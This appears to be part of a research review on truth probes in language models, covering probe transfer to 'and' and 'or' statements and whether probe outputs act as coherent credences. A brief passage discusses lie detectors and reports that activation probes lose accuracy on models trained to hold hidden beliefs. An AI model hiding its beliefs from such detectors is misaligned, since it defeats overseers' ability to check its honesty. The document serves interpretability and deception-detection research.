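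Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, applied the retraining test to ten models. They altered true and false statements in ways that should not affect a model's grasp of the facts, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. Negation did not harm the performance of a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, so they attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's failure to the trained probe and not to the model's representations. Typos, inverted word order and translation into French or Spanish did lower the scores of retrained probes, so in those cases the problem does seem to be in the model. More capable models were not more robust. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, lost separability fastest as sentences became less predictable, and the small Gemma-3 4B lost it slowest. A method based on the models' own true/false answers showed a slight trend in the opposite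 direction.

They tested no compounds, but the finding matters for interpreting a probe's poor score on compounds. The unusual opening "It is the case both that..." could itself make the truth signal less clear, apart from any effect of the connective. Testing single claims with similarly stiff wording, such as "It is the case that the city of Paris is in France", would measure that loss separately.

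Some evidence favours Bao and colleagues. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie. But the activation probes lost much of their accuracy on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, so the improvement didn't carry over to this harder case. Models can also be bad at logic. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* reports that they often choose wrongly among answer options joined by "and", "or" or "neither/nor" even when they judge each part correctly. Its remedy is to show the model only the individual claims and combine their scores outside the model. Someone with a good probe for atomic statements could do the same, and would then not need the probe to transfer.

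### General directions that single training sets miss

A general truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a strong model by the standards of this literature. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well among these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the material together did well on everything, so a general direction existed that no single training set had picked out.

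On their account, truth directions range from fully general to specific to one domain, and a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these. That fits the blend of truth and association described above, and it suggests training probes on statements where the two disagree. Negated statements are one example, and adding them helped Bürger and colleagues' direction separate true compounds from false ones.

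The logical set is the closest to "and" and "or" statements. It contains statements such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", whose truth depends on their form and not on any fact about the world. The first general direction classified these with 85% accuracy, the lowest of any domain. So a shared direction extends to truths that the model has to work out, but less reliably. Because the statements don't vary the truth of two factual parts independently, the set can't be used to test whether a probe responds to the parts or to the whole.

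Ying and colleagues also give a reason not to rely heavily on the angles between truth directions. Activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, but ordinary cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally. A version that weights dimensions by how much activations vary along them predicted probe transfer almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). Two truth directions that look nearly perpendicular, like those for prompted and unprompted statements, may therefore still rank sentences in much the same order.

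Their steering experiment fits the one-direction view less well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushing activations along most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the questions were purely factual, which favours the specific directions. But Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination that probes can find but the model doesn't use. A probe trained jointly on single claims, "and" statements and "or" statements could succeed in the same way, by combining several narrower directions into one.

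## Why "or" statements are harder to read than "and" statements

Probes trained on single claims transfer less well to "or" statements than to "and" statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes ranked "or" statements less accurately than "and" statements for three of the six topics. In the TruthfulQA experiment, CCS probes trained on simple answers scored about 75% on "and" answers but only 61% to 64% on "or" answers. There is little other direct evidence, because Poulis and colleagues tested no "or" statements and Bürger and colleagues give one average for both connectives.

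Probes trained on labelled "or" answers reached 97% in the same experiment, so the puzzle is why a probe trained on simpler statements misses so much of the information.

A small part of the gap may come from the design of the tests. In the three topics where Bao and colleagues found the gap, half of the "or" sentences have one true part and half have none. About one in six of the false "and" sentences has two false parts, and these are easier to tell from true ones. If a probe only added up noisy signals for the parts, this difference alone could lower its AUROC on "or" by up to about 4 points, by this report's calculation. The drop in the TruthfulQA experiment is much larger.

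### Models that misjudge "or" statements themselves

If a model gets "or" statements wrong, a probe that reads the model correctly will get them wrong too. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how well seven open models judge the statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics. Their neutral prompt told the model it was an AI assistant and asked it to judge each statement by answering only "True" or "False". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

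| Model | Affirmative single claims | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 93 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 78 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 90 | 55 |

The models got nearly all the facts right, yet every one scored 5 to 42 points lower on "or" than on "and". Three of them scored little better than chance on "or". Telling the models to be honest changed the "or" score by less than 4 points for six of the seven. Size matters within the Llama family, but Mistral-7B beat the larger Qwen2.5-14B by 27 points. All seven models date from 2024 and had to answer at once, so the scores are a poor guide to newer models that reason before answering.

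Suppose Llama-3.1-8B treats "Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam" as false. The sentence is true, since Malacca is in Malaysia, but a probe that labels it false matches how the model treats it. That is the right label for lie detection, because a model that asserts something it treats as false is lying even if the statement is true. Researchers who score probes only against the facts would count the label as an error.

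However, a low score doesn't prove that the model can't tell true "or" statements from false ones. Half of the statements are true, so an accuracy of 53% means only that the model answers "True" about 6 percentage points more often for true statements than for false ones. The model could be almost guessing, answering "True" for 53% of true statements and 47% of false ones. It could also answer "True" almost always (100% and 94%) or almost never (6% and 0%). A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.4 for every true statement and 0.1 for every false one separates them perfectly, but it answers "False" every time.

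The average also doesn't show which sentences are misclassified. The next table gives this report's calculation of how a model would score on "or" statements if it knew every fact but consistently followed one wrong rule.

| Rule for answering "True" | Bürger and colleagues' six topics | Marks and Tegmark's cities |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one part is true | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| both parts are true | 51.4% | 58.6% |
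| always, or never | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models score about as well as a model that requires both parts to be true, which is the correct rule for "and". They also score about as well as a model that gives the same answer every time. Separate results for each combination of true and false parts would show which description is right.

*OrLog* (2026) compares a language model's own reasoning about search queries with a system that feeds probabilities for the separate conditions into a symbolic logic engine. It measures how often the top-ranked result is correct, which doesn't depend on a cut-off between "True" and "False". The symbolic system gained at most about 2 percentage points on "A and B" queries. Its largest gain came on simple "A or B" queries, with both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A general leaning towards "yes" is unlikely to explain this gain, because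 it should raise all the candidates for a query together. Difficulty with "or" therefore isn't confined to the smallest models or to oddly worded test sentences.

Even so, misjudgement may not fully explain the probe results in Llama-3.1-8B. Long and colleagues trained the TTPD probe developed by Bürger and colleagues on affirmative and negated single claims, then tested it on six datasets of "and" sentences, six of "or" sentences and two of more varied claims. With the neutral prompt, the probe averaged 86% across these fourteen datasets at layer 16, while the model's own answers averaged 73%, by this report's calculation. Even if the probe was perfect on the other eight datasets, it must have averaged at least 66% on the "or" datasets, compared with 53% for the model's answers. In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the best probe and the model's answers both averaged 86%.

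This calculation weights all fourteen sets equally and assumes that the labels were the statements' real truth values. If they were, some of the information about "or" in Llama-3.1-8B is lost between layer 16 and the answer. But some of the paper's wording suggests that the labels were the model's own answers. In that case, the 86% would mean that the probe usually agrees with the model, including when the model is wrong.

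A direct test would use only the "or" statements that the model answers wrongly, and check whether the probe's output matches the model's answer or the correct one. If misjudgement explains the gap, it should match the model's answer. The gap should also be small in Llama-3.1-70B, whose answers are almost as accurate on "or" as on "and". The probe would have to be trained on activations from the same prompt that produces the answers, because Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements transfer poorly to activations recorded when the model is prompted for a verdict.

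### "Or" read as "one but not both"

The datasets use the inclusive "or", but in everyday English "either ... or" often suggests that only one option holds, as in "you can have either soup or salad". A model that reads "or" as exclusive would classify a statement as false when both its parts are true.

Both parts are true in only about 8.6% of Marks and Tegmark's "or" sentences, so by this report's arithmetic, reading "or" as exclusive can lower accuracy there by at most 8.6 percentage points. If sentences with two true parts scored like false ones, AUROC would fall by the same amount, from 1 to 0.914.

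In Bürger and colleagues' data, only the scientific facts include "or" sentences with two true parts. Reading "or" as "one or the other but not both" can therefore lower accuracy by 1.4 points when averaged over the six topics, which is too little to explain why Llama-3.1-8B's answers were 40 points less accurate on "or" than on "and". That reading also can't explain the gap Bao and colleagues found, since their three topics have no such sentences.

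On TruthfulQA, however, a mixture of inclusive and exclusive readings could explain the poor results on "or", as the researcher who ran the experiment suspected. TruthfulQA lists several correct answers to each question, so many of the true "or" items may join two correct answers. If all of them did, a model with an exclusive reading would get every true item wrong and lose 50 points. Ruling out this explanation would require knowing what share of the true items join two correct answers.

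A researcher could test how the model interprets "or" with Marks and Tegmark's existing sentences by comparing the average probe score when both parts are true with the average when only one is. With about 129 sentences of the first kind and 621 of the second, the standard error of the difference would be about a tenth of the scores' standard deviation. If the model treats "or" as exclusive, sentences with two true parts should score like those with none. If it treats "or" as inclusive and the probe tracks the truth of the whole sentence, they should score like those with one. If the probe tracks a plain sum of the parts, they should score highest.

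Adding "or both" to the end of each sentence would be a second check. If an exclusive reading of "or" was the problem, this should raise the scores of sentences with two true parts and make little difference to the rest.

### True, but odd to say

Someone who knows that Malacca is in Malaysia would not normally say that it is in Malaysia or Vietnam. The statement is true, but it suggests that the speaker doesn't know which country Malacca is in. "Malacca is in Malaysia or on the Moon" is even stranger, because the second option is absurd.

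"And" statements don't have this problem, because a person who knows two facts can sensibly state both. A probe that responded partly to how natural a statement sounds could therefore do well on "and" statements but give low scores to true "or" statements.

Linguists have debated whether the suggestion of uncertainty belongs to the meaning of "or" or only to the way people use it. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, discuss an analysis by Mandelkern that makes it part of the meaning. On this analysis, "p or q" means

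$$(p \lor q) \land \Diamond p \land \Diamond q,$$

where $\lor$ is the ordinary inclusive "or" and $\Diamond$ stands for "it is possible that". The statement is true only if at least one part is true and each part is possible. "Possible" can have several senses, one of which is "possible as far as the speaker knows".

For a speaker who knows all the relevant facts, a part of an "or" statement is possible in that sense only if it is true. The formula then reduces to $p \land q$, so "or" has the same truth table as "and". (The reduction is this report's own.) A fully informed speaker would be right to reject "Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam", and the dataset would be wrong to label it "true". A model that followed this rule would score 51.4% on the six topics, close to the actual scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This match suggests that the two models may follow the rule,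 but a model that always answered "False" would score nearly the same.

Boguraev and colleagues also tested whether people and language models are sensitive to the possibilities that an "or" statement raises. Participants read that Lucas would move to France or Germany when he was young, or to Italy or France when he was older. They then completed his statement that he would relocate to "France or Germany or Italy or ...". A second "France" would refer to a different possibility from the first, moving there when he was older, even though it looks redundant. In this condition, 72% of participants repeated "France", compared with 28% when the first sentence only listed the countries.

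Twelve language models showed a broadly similar contrast, although the smallest ones did worse. To find the cause, the researchers copied activations between sentences. They took the activation at a mention of "France" that the context linked to studying physics and inserted it at an ambiguous mention elsewhere. This made the model more likely to continue with physics. Copying from the mention linked to maths likewise made the model more likely to continue with maths.

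The models therefore keep track of the separate possibilities that "or" introduces, which is one requirement for treating "Malaysia or Vietnam" as odd. But the experiments measured how models continue a sentence and didn't use truth judgements or truth probes. Boguraev and colleagues also say their account neither confirms nor refutes any particular formal analysis.

Other evidence suggests that truth probes track more than what a speaker is likely to say. Among Marks and Tegmark's negated Spanish statements, Llama-2-70B tends to give true statements lower probabilities than false ones (a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability). Probes trained on both affirmative and negated city statements still did better on these Spanish statements than probes trained on affirmative ones alone.

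Many true negated statements are also odd. Few people would have a reason to say that the Spanish word "dos" does not mean "enemy". Bao and colleagues trained their probes on such statements, labelled as true, which should have taught the probes to ignore some kinds of oddness. Their gap on "or" is therefore harder to attribute to oddness, unless the suggestion that the speaker is unsure affects the activations differently. CCS in the TruthfulQA experiment had no labels to teach it to ignore how natural a statement sounds.

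Rewording the sentences would test the explanation. "At least one of these statements is true: Malacca is in Malaysia; Malacca is in Vietnam" has the same truth conditions as the "or" version, but it doesn't suggest that the speaker is unsure about Malacca. A researcher would use only sentences with exactly one true part or none, so that an exclusive reading makes no difference, and measure the gap in score between the true sentences and the false ones. If oddness was the problem, the gap should be wider with the new wording than with "or". Any constant shift caused by the new wording would affect true and false sentences equally, so it wouldn't change the gap.

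Another version could keep "or" and add a speaker with a reason to use it, such as a quiz contestant who has narrowed the answer to two countries. If this improves both the model's answers and the probe's scores, the oddness of the "or" statements probably caused the model's misjudgements as well. If neither change helps, the model is more likely to have trouble combining the parts.

### A threshold in the wrong place

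A probe may rank "or" statements well and still label many of them wrongly, because its threshold comes from single claims. This would hurt "or" more than "and" only if the threshold were too high, so that statements with one true part fell below it. Such a statement is true with "or" but false with "and", so the probe would mislabel only the "or" version. Most or all of the true "or" statements in these datasets have only one true part.

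Length is unlikely to explain the difference between "and" and "or", although the truth signal weakens in longer sentences. Bürger and colleagues suggest that it weakens because a longer text activates more concepts while normalisation keeps the overall size of the activation about the same, leaving less for each concept. But most of their "or" sentences are shorter than their "and" sentences, because a phrase such as "it is in Vietnam" replaces a full second statement. Bao and colleagues restored the full wording, which made the lengths similar, and still found weaker transfer to "or". The words "either" and "or" might shift the score in some other way.

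A shift of this kind can't explain Bao and colleagues' result, because they measured AUROC within each topic, and AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It could explain much more of the TruthfulQA result, which is an accuracy at a fixed cut-off. The same is true of the answers that Long and colleagues collected, where the cut-off is the point at which "True" and "False" are equally likely. When Marks and Tegmark moved this cut-off for Llama-2's answers so that half of the statements were classified as true, accuracy rose by a few percentage points. That figure isn't specific to "or" statements, for which the gain might be larger.

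The simplest check is to report AUROC alongside accuracy for each connective, for both the probe and the model's answers. If the threshold is the problem, AUROC should be about as high for "or" as for "and", and resetting the threshold on a small separate sample should close the accuracy gap. If the scores don't separate true "or" statements from false ones, AUROC will be low and no threshold will help.

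Using a separate threshold for each connective would bring back the problem with centring. A stricter test would fit one new threshold to "and" and "or" sentences together, using the same pairs of parts for both, with all four combinations of true and false equally common. A probe that reads the truth of the whole sentence could still do well on both connectives, but a plain sum of the parts that was perfect on one would be only about 50% accurate on the other.

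## What degrees of belief read from activations must satisfy

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Probe outputs fall in the same range, so an output of 0.8 can be read as meaning that the model is 80% sure of a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) read outputs this way in *Truth-value judgment in language models* and call the probes "belief probes". Compound statements are a strict test of this reading, because the laws of probability limit the credence an "and" or "or" statement can have, given the credences of its parts. The worked numbers below are this report's own unless a study is named.

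### From a score to a credence

A linear probe first produces a raw score $s$, which $\sigma$ turns into an output $p$ between 0 and 1. The raw score is the log-odds of that output:

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logistic function turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5, a score of 2 into 0.88 and a score of 4 into 0.98. This scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling every weight in a probe changes an output of 0.73 to 0.88, but the probe still ranks all the statements in the same order. Schouten and colleagues point out that the confidence of a linear CCS probe depends only on the length of its weight vector. The scale of a mass-mean probe comes from the distance between two average activations, which has no obvious connection to strength of belief either.

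Calibration gives a probe's scores a meaning. A probe is calibrated if 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true, and so on for every other score. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on about 55% of their statements and used another 20% to convert raw scores into calibrated probabilities. They warn that this doesn't make the outputs identical to the model's own credences. Suppose a model is completely sure of 100 statements, 20 of them are false, and its activations don't reveal which. A calibrated probe would give each statement 0.8, but the model's credence in each is 1.

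Calibration also depends on the mix of statements. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the extreme case of a method that always outputs the model's overall accuracy. This method is perfectly calibrated on the whole test set, but it can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones and can be badly wrong on subsets of the test set.

A probe can fail in a similar way on compound sentences. If it adds strong signals for the two parts and ignores the connective, it outputs nearly 1 when both parts are true, 0.5 when one is, and nearly 0 when neither is. Marks and Tegmark's two compound datasets each contain about 621 sentences with exactly one true part, which are all false in the "and" dataset and all true in the "or" dataset. If a researcher pools the datasets, about half of the sentences scored at 0.5 are true, so the probe is almost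 perfectly calibrated. Yet it gives 0.5 to hundreds of sentences whose truth value follows directly from the connective and facts the probe reads correctly.

### The laws for "and" and "or"

For any two statements $A$ and $B$, a coherent set of credences must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\} \;\le\; P(A\wedge B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A),\,P(B)\},$$

$$P(A\vee B) = P(A)+P(B)-P(A\wedge B).$$

If $P(A)$ is 0.9 and $P(B)$ is 0.8, the "and" statement can't be more probable than 0.8, because $B$ is true whenever both parts are. It also can't be less probable than 0.7, because $A$ is false with probability 0.1 and $B$ with probability 0.2, which leaves at least 0.7 for both being true. The equation for "or" subtracts $P(A\wedge B)$ because adding the two credences counts twice the cases where both parts are true.

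| $P(A)$ | $P(B)$ | Allowed range for "and" | Allowed range for "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.99 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.99 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 |

The width of each range is the distance from the credence in the more certain part to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the model is nearly sure about either part, the laws almost fix its credence in the compound, and they allow a wide range only when it is unsure about both. Compounds of easy facts about cities therefore test little beyond whether the model follows the truth table.

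The laws also set a minimum for how much the connective must change the credence. An "or" statement is at least as probable as its more probable part, and an "and" statement is at most as probable as its less probable part. Replacing "and" with "or" must therefore raise the credence by at least the difference between $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. If the parts have credences of 0.95 and 0.05, the rise must be at least 0.9. If a probe's scores don't depend on the connective, they are coherent only when the two parts have equal credences.

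### Why credences do not compose

The truth values of two statements determine the truth value of their "and" or "or" compound, but a model's credences in the two statements don't determine its credence in the compound. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.5 to "Malacca is in Malaysia" and 0.5 to "Malacca is in Vietnam". The table pairs "Malacca is in Malaysia" with three other statements that also have a credence of 0.5.

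| Second statement | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| the same claim in other words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| an unrelated claim | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "Malacca is in Vietnam" | 0 | 1 |

All three rows have the same inputs, so no formula that uses only the two credences can be right in every row. The model also has to represent how the claims are related. This limits the compositional view, because separate truth values for the parts are enough to evaluate a compound when the model is certain of both, but separate degrees of belief are not. In the "or" sentences that Bürger and colleagues built from rival endings, for example, the endings can't both be true, so the credence in each sentence should be the sum of the credences in its parts.

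Adding raw scores fails even when the parts are independent. Raw scores are log-odds, so a probe that adds up signals for the parts adds their log-odds. Two parts with probabilities of 0.5 each have log-odds of 0, while parts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have log-odds of about 4.6 and −4.6. Both pairs add up to 0, so any rule based on the sum gives both "and" statements the same probability. The correct probabilities are 0.25 for the first and about 0.01 for the second.

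The sum also breaks the upper limit on "and". Two parts with credences of 0.9 have odds of 9 to 1 each. Adding their log-odds multiplies the odds to 81 to 1, which gives the compound a credence of 0.988, higher than either part. Subtracting a constant from the total, as centring does, doesn't fix this, because the compound still scores higher than $A$ whenever the log-odds of $B$ are larger than the constant. A sum can therefore classify every compound correctly and still give credences that break the limit.

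### Training a probe on the laws themselves

CCS already trains on one law of probability, that a statement and its negation have credences adding up to 1. The researcher who ran the TruthfulQA experiment suggested extending this to compounds, in the hope that more constraints would stop CCS from picking up irrelevant features. The proposal, which the experiment didn't test, was to add these two terms to the loss:

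$$L_{\text{and}} = \big[p_\wedge - p_1p_2\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{or}} = \big[p_\vee - p_1 - p_2 + p_1p_2\big]^2.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probe's outputs for the parts, and $p_\wedge$ and $p_\vee$ are its outputs for the compounds. The product $p_1p_2$ is the right credence for "and" only if the parts are independent. Independence is a poor assumption for TruthfulQA because the experiment joined answers to the same question. Two correct answers may mean nearly the same thing, while a correct and an incorrect answer often contradict each other.

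If two parts of an "and" statement are wordings of the same claim, and each has a credence of 0.5, the coherent credence in the "and" statement is also 0.5. The loss instead uses the product of the two credences, 0.25, as its target, so the coherent answer gets a penalty of 0.0625. This penalty disappears only if the credence in the claim is 0 or 1, so the loss pushes the probe toward certainty even where the model may be uncertain. The error is small when the model is nearly sure about either part, because the product is then close to the correct credence.

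A loss that uses only the laws avoids the assumption. Writing $[z]_+$ for $\max(0,z)$, it is

$$L_{\text{laws}} = \big[p_\wedge - \min(p_1,p_2)\big]_+^2 + \big[p_1+p_2-1-p_\wedge\big]_+^2 + \big[p_\wedge+p_\vee-p_1-p_2\big]^2.$$

The first two terms penalise an "and" score outside the allowed range, and the last enforces the equation for "or". The total is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all four outputs, whether or not the parts are related. The same formula can be used to test an existing probe without further training. Either loss would also determine which end of the direction means "true", which is how Burns and colleagues suggested using compounds.

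However, a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies the weaker loss perfectly, whereas the product rule would penalise that probe. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, ran into this problem when training language models' answers, not probes, to be coherent. The method measures incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's credences. Suppose a model gives $A$ 0.7 and "$A$ and $B$" 0.9. A bettor who buys half a bet on $A$ and sells half a bet on "$A$ and $B$" gains at least 0.1, whether or not $A$ and $B$ are true. That profit also equals the smallest change that makes the credences coherent, which here means moving each by 0.1, to 0.8. The measure requires no assumption of independence.

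When Dragonevskiy trained models only to reduce this profit, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative credences. Adding a calibration term prevented the collapse without lowering accuracy on the task. For a probe, the confidence term in CCS or a few labelled statements could also prevent such a collapse.

Neither loss reliably singles out the model's own beliefs. A probe could instead find a feature that tracks the share of people who believe a statement. If each person's beliefs are coherent, that share obeys every law above, because an average of coherent credences is also coherent, so the probe would pass the test. It might fail the product rule when opinions cluster, but a model's real credences in related claims would fail it for the same reason.

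### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Coherence alone is not enough to distinguish a belief from a feature that merely behaves like one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** means the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer. If the representation gives credences, they should do well on a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where the truth is also what most people believe.

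**Coherence** means that credences should obey the laws of probability and that all-or-nothing beliefs should be logically consistent, or nearly so. The representation should also be "rich", meaning that the same method of measurement works on logical combinations of sentences. If a probe measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also measure belief in the two joined by "and". The credence should stay the same if the two halves are swapped, or if a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same credence.

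Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, standard theories define degrees of belief over whole families of logically related propositions, not over isolated sentences. Second, a measurement that changes with superficial wording is unreliable. Third, without some coherence, we can't attribute a single view of the world to the model. If it seems to believe that seven is larger than two but not that two is smaller than seven, it is unclear what it believes.

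**Uniformity** means that one decoding method works across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can reveal beliefs about medicine. **Use** means that the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output. Researchers can test for use by intervening on the representation. Schouten and colleagues found some evidence of it this way in Llama-2-13B. When they pushed a premise's activations towards "false", the probe's credence in conclusions that followed from the premise fell by at most about ten percentage points.

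One objection to requiring coherence is that the standard is too strict. Humans aren't perfectly coherent, and Dragonevskiy notes that even checking full coherence over many logically connected statements is computationally intractable in general. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that coherence comes in degrees, and that people are coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. Another objection is that coherence isn't sufficient, since popular opinion can be coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein agree, which is why they also require use and accuracy.

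True and false "and" statements separate at later layers than true and false simple statements. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model may evaluate $A$, then $B$, and only then the whole. A method could still be uniform in their sense if it predicted the right layer for each kind of sentence. But if a researcher picks the best layer for each dataset after seeing the labels, the result shows only that truth can be read from the activations, and a uniform way of reading it remains to be shown.

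### Whether language models have credences at all

The standards assume that it makes sense to hold a language model to the laws of probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to doubt this in *Are Language Models Rational?* and answer both.

The first argument against requiring coherence is based on how models are trained. People learn from a world without contradictions, so their beliefs ought to be consistent. A language model learns to predict text, which does contain contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models trained only to predict text. But further training can reward truthful answers, which makes truth part of what the model's internal states are for. They apply to such models a standard result from philosophy, that for any incoherent set of credences, some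 coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. This gives a reason for models trained to be truthful to have coherent credences.

The doubt about prediction may also be weaker for compounds than it first appears. Suppose a corpus has two writers, each with coherent beliefs, who disagree about $A$. A perfect predictor of their text averages their views, and the average is coherent, so their disagreement makes the predictor uncertain without breaking the conjunction rule. Dragonevskiy shows that trouble arises when the writers also differ in style, because the predictor might then give $A$ a probability of 0.8 after one style of question and 0.2 after the other. More data or a larger model wouldn't remove this gap. A test of compounds should therefore put the parts and the compound in the same format.

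The second doubt is that the model's probabilities belong to the next token and not to propositions. A high probability for "France" after "Paris is in" is a forecast about text. Hofweber and colleagues answer with a definition. Ask the model whether it is the case that $A$, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing:

$$\text{credence}(A) = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree})+P(\text{disagree})}.$$

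A simple version of the definition uses only "yes" and "no". The definition gives every proposition a credence without assuming that the credences are coherent, so coherence can still be tested. It measures what a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it wouldn't work for a model that lies. A reading from activations would be most valuable for such a model, but their argument doesn't show that a probe's output is the same quantity as the credence defined this way.

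There is also evidence that some models have something that functions as a credence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden degree of belief from many of a model's responses and uses it to predict the others. For the best models, a single stated probability achieves over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. In weak models, stated probabilities summarise the inferred belief much less well, and that belief is much less coherently related to the models' actions. Most probe studies of compound statements use small or older models, where credences may be hardest to find.

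### How coherent the measured credences are

Schouten and colleagues tested how a probe's credence in a sentence depends on the sentences before it. They gave Llama-2 and OLMo models a hypothesis alone, and then with a relevant premise, an unrelated premise, or a premise with its characters scrambled. The second half of an "and" sentence is similar to the hypothesis in that it follows other text, the first half.

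On average, relevant premises moved the probes' scores in the right direction. In Llama-2-7B, a mass-mean probe trained on science questions with premises gave hypotheses a mean score of 0.50 on their own, 0.86 after premises that supported them and 0.16 after premises that contradicted them. But scrambled premises moved the score about half as far as the real ones, and unrelated premises about 60% as far. For some probes trained without premises, meaningless text had as large an effect as relevant text. If irrelevant words can move a score this much, a compound statement could break the laws of probability just because it contains more text than either part.

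Dies and colleagues ran the closest existing test of probe credences on joined statements, using 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their probes assign probabilities to "true", "false" and "neither", with "neither" for statements about invented things. They trained one probe on single statements and another on sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$", then checked whether the outputs could come from one probability distribution.

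Under the paper's rules, "Given $x$, $P$" is true only when $P$ is true and $x$ is not false. One of the four conditions for coherence is therefore that the joined sentence can't be more probable than $P$, which is a version of the upper limit on "and". At most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions exactly, but most violations were modest. The typical model's outputs needed an average adjustment of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

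These averages cover nine numbers per pair, so they could hide larger individual errors. For word meanings, if all of the adjustment fell on two of the nine, each would have to move by about 0.13. The approximate coherence also comes partly from training, because Dies and colleagues trained the second probe on joined sentences labelled according to the rules. Any accurate, calibrated probe would come fairly close to coherence on such data, but a probe trained only on single claims might not.

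They also trained a probe on sentences of the form "$x$ and $P$", and found that "$P$ and $x$" gave different probabilities. This directly fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that order should not matter. It also means that a violation of the bounds tells us little if it is smaller than the change from swapping the halves.

More studies have tested the confidence that models express in their answers. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked on 50 English items whether models gave "$A$ and $B$" a higher probability than $A$. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. Across ten languages, Haiku's rate ranged from 5% to 15%. The probabilities that recent models state therefore largely stay within the upper limit. However, 50 items could miss an error rate of a few per cent, and the test doesn't cover the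 lower limit.

The method of measurement can affect the results as much as the choice of model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the error was 0.122 with stated probabilities and 0.293 with the probability of the first token in the answer. The second method is much like the "yes" and "no" version of Hofweber and colleagues' definition.

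Matta and colleagues tested three measures of confidence on two-step questions against the general product rule, $P(A\wedge B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$, where the last factor is the probability of $B$ given $A$. This rule doesn't assume independence. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, stated confidence differed from the rule by 0.06 on average, while confidence based on how often 16 sampled answers agreed differed by 0.26. By the second measure, the model was more confident in the full question than in its easier second step 31% of the time, though some of these cases could be sampling noise.

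The stated confidences looked coherent mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. They were poorly calibrated on another set of questions. Dragonevskiy saw the same pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters, which showed almost no measurable incoherence and had near-maximal confidence on most items. Probes can have the same problem, because multiplying a probe's weights by a large number pushes every output towards 0 or 1, and the laws then require only that the labels fit the truth table. A coherence score is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many outputs are well away from both 0 and 1.

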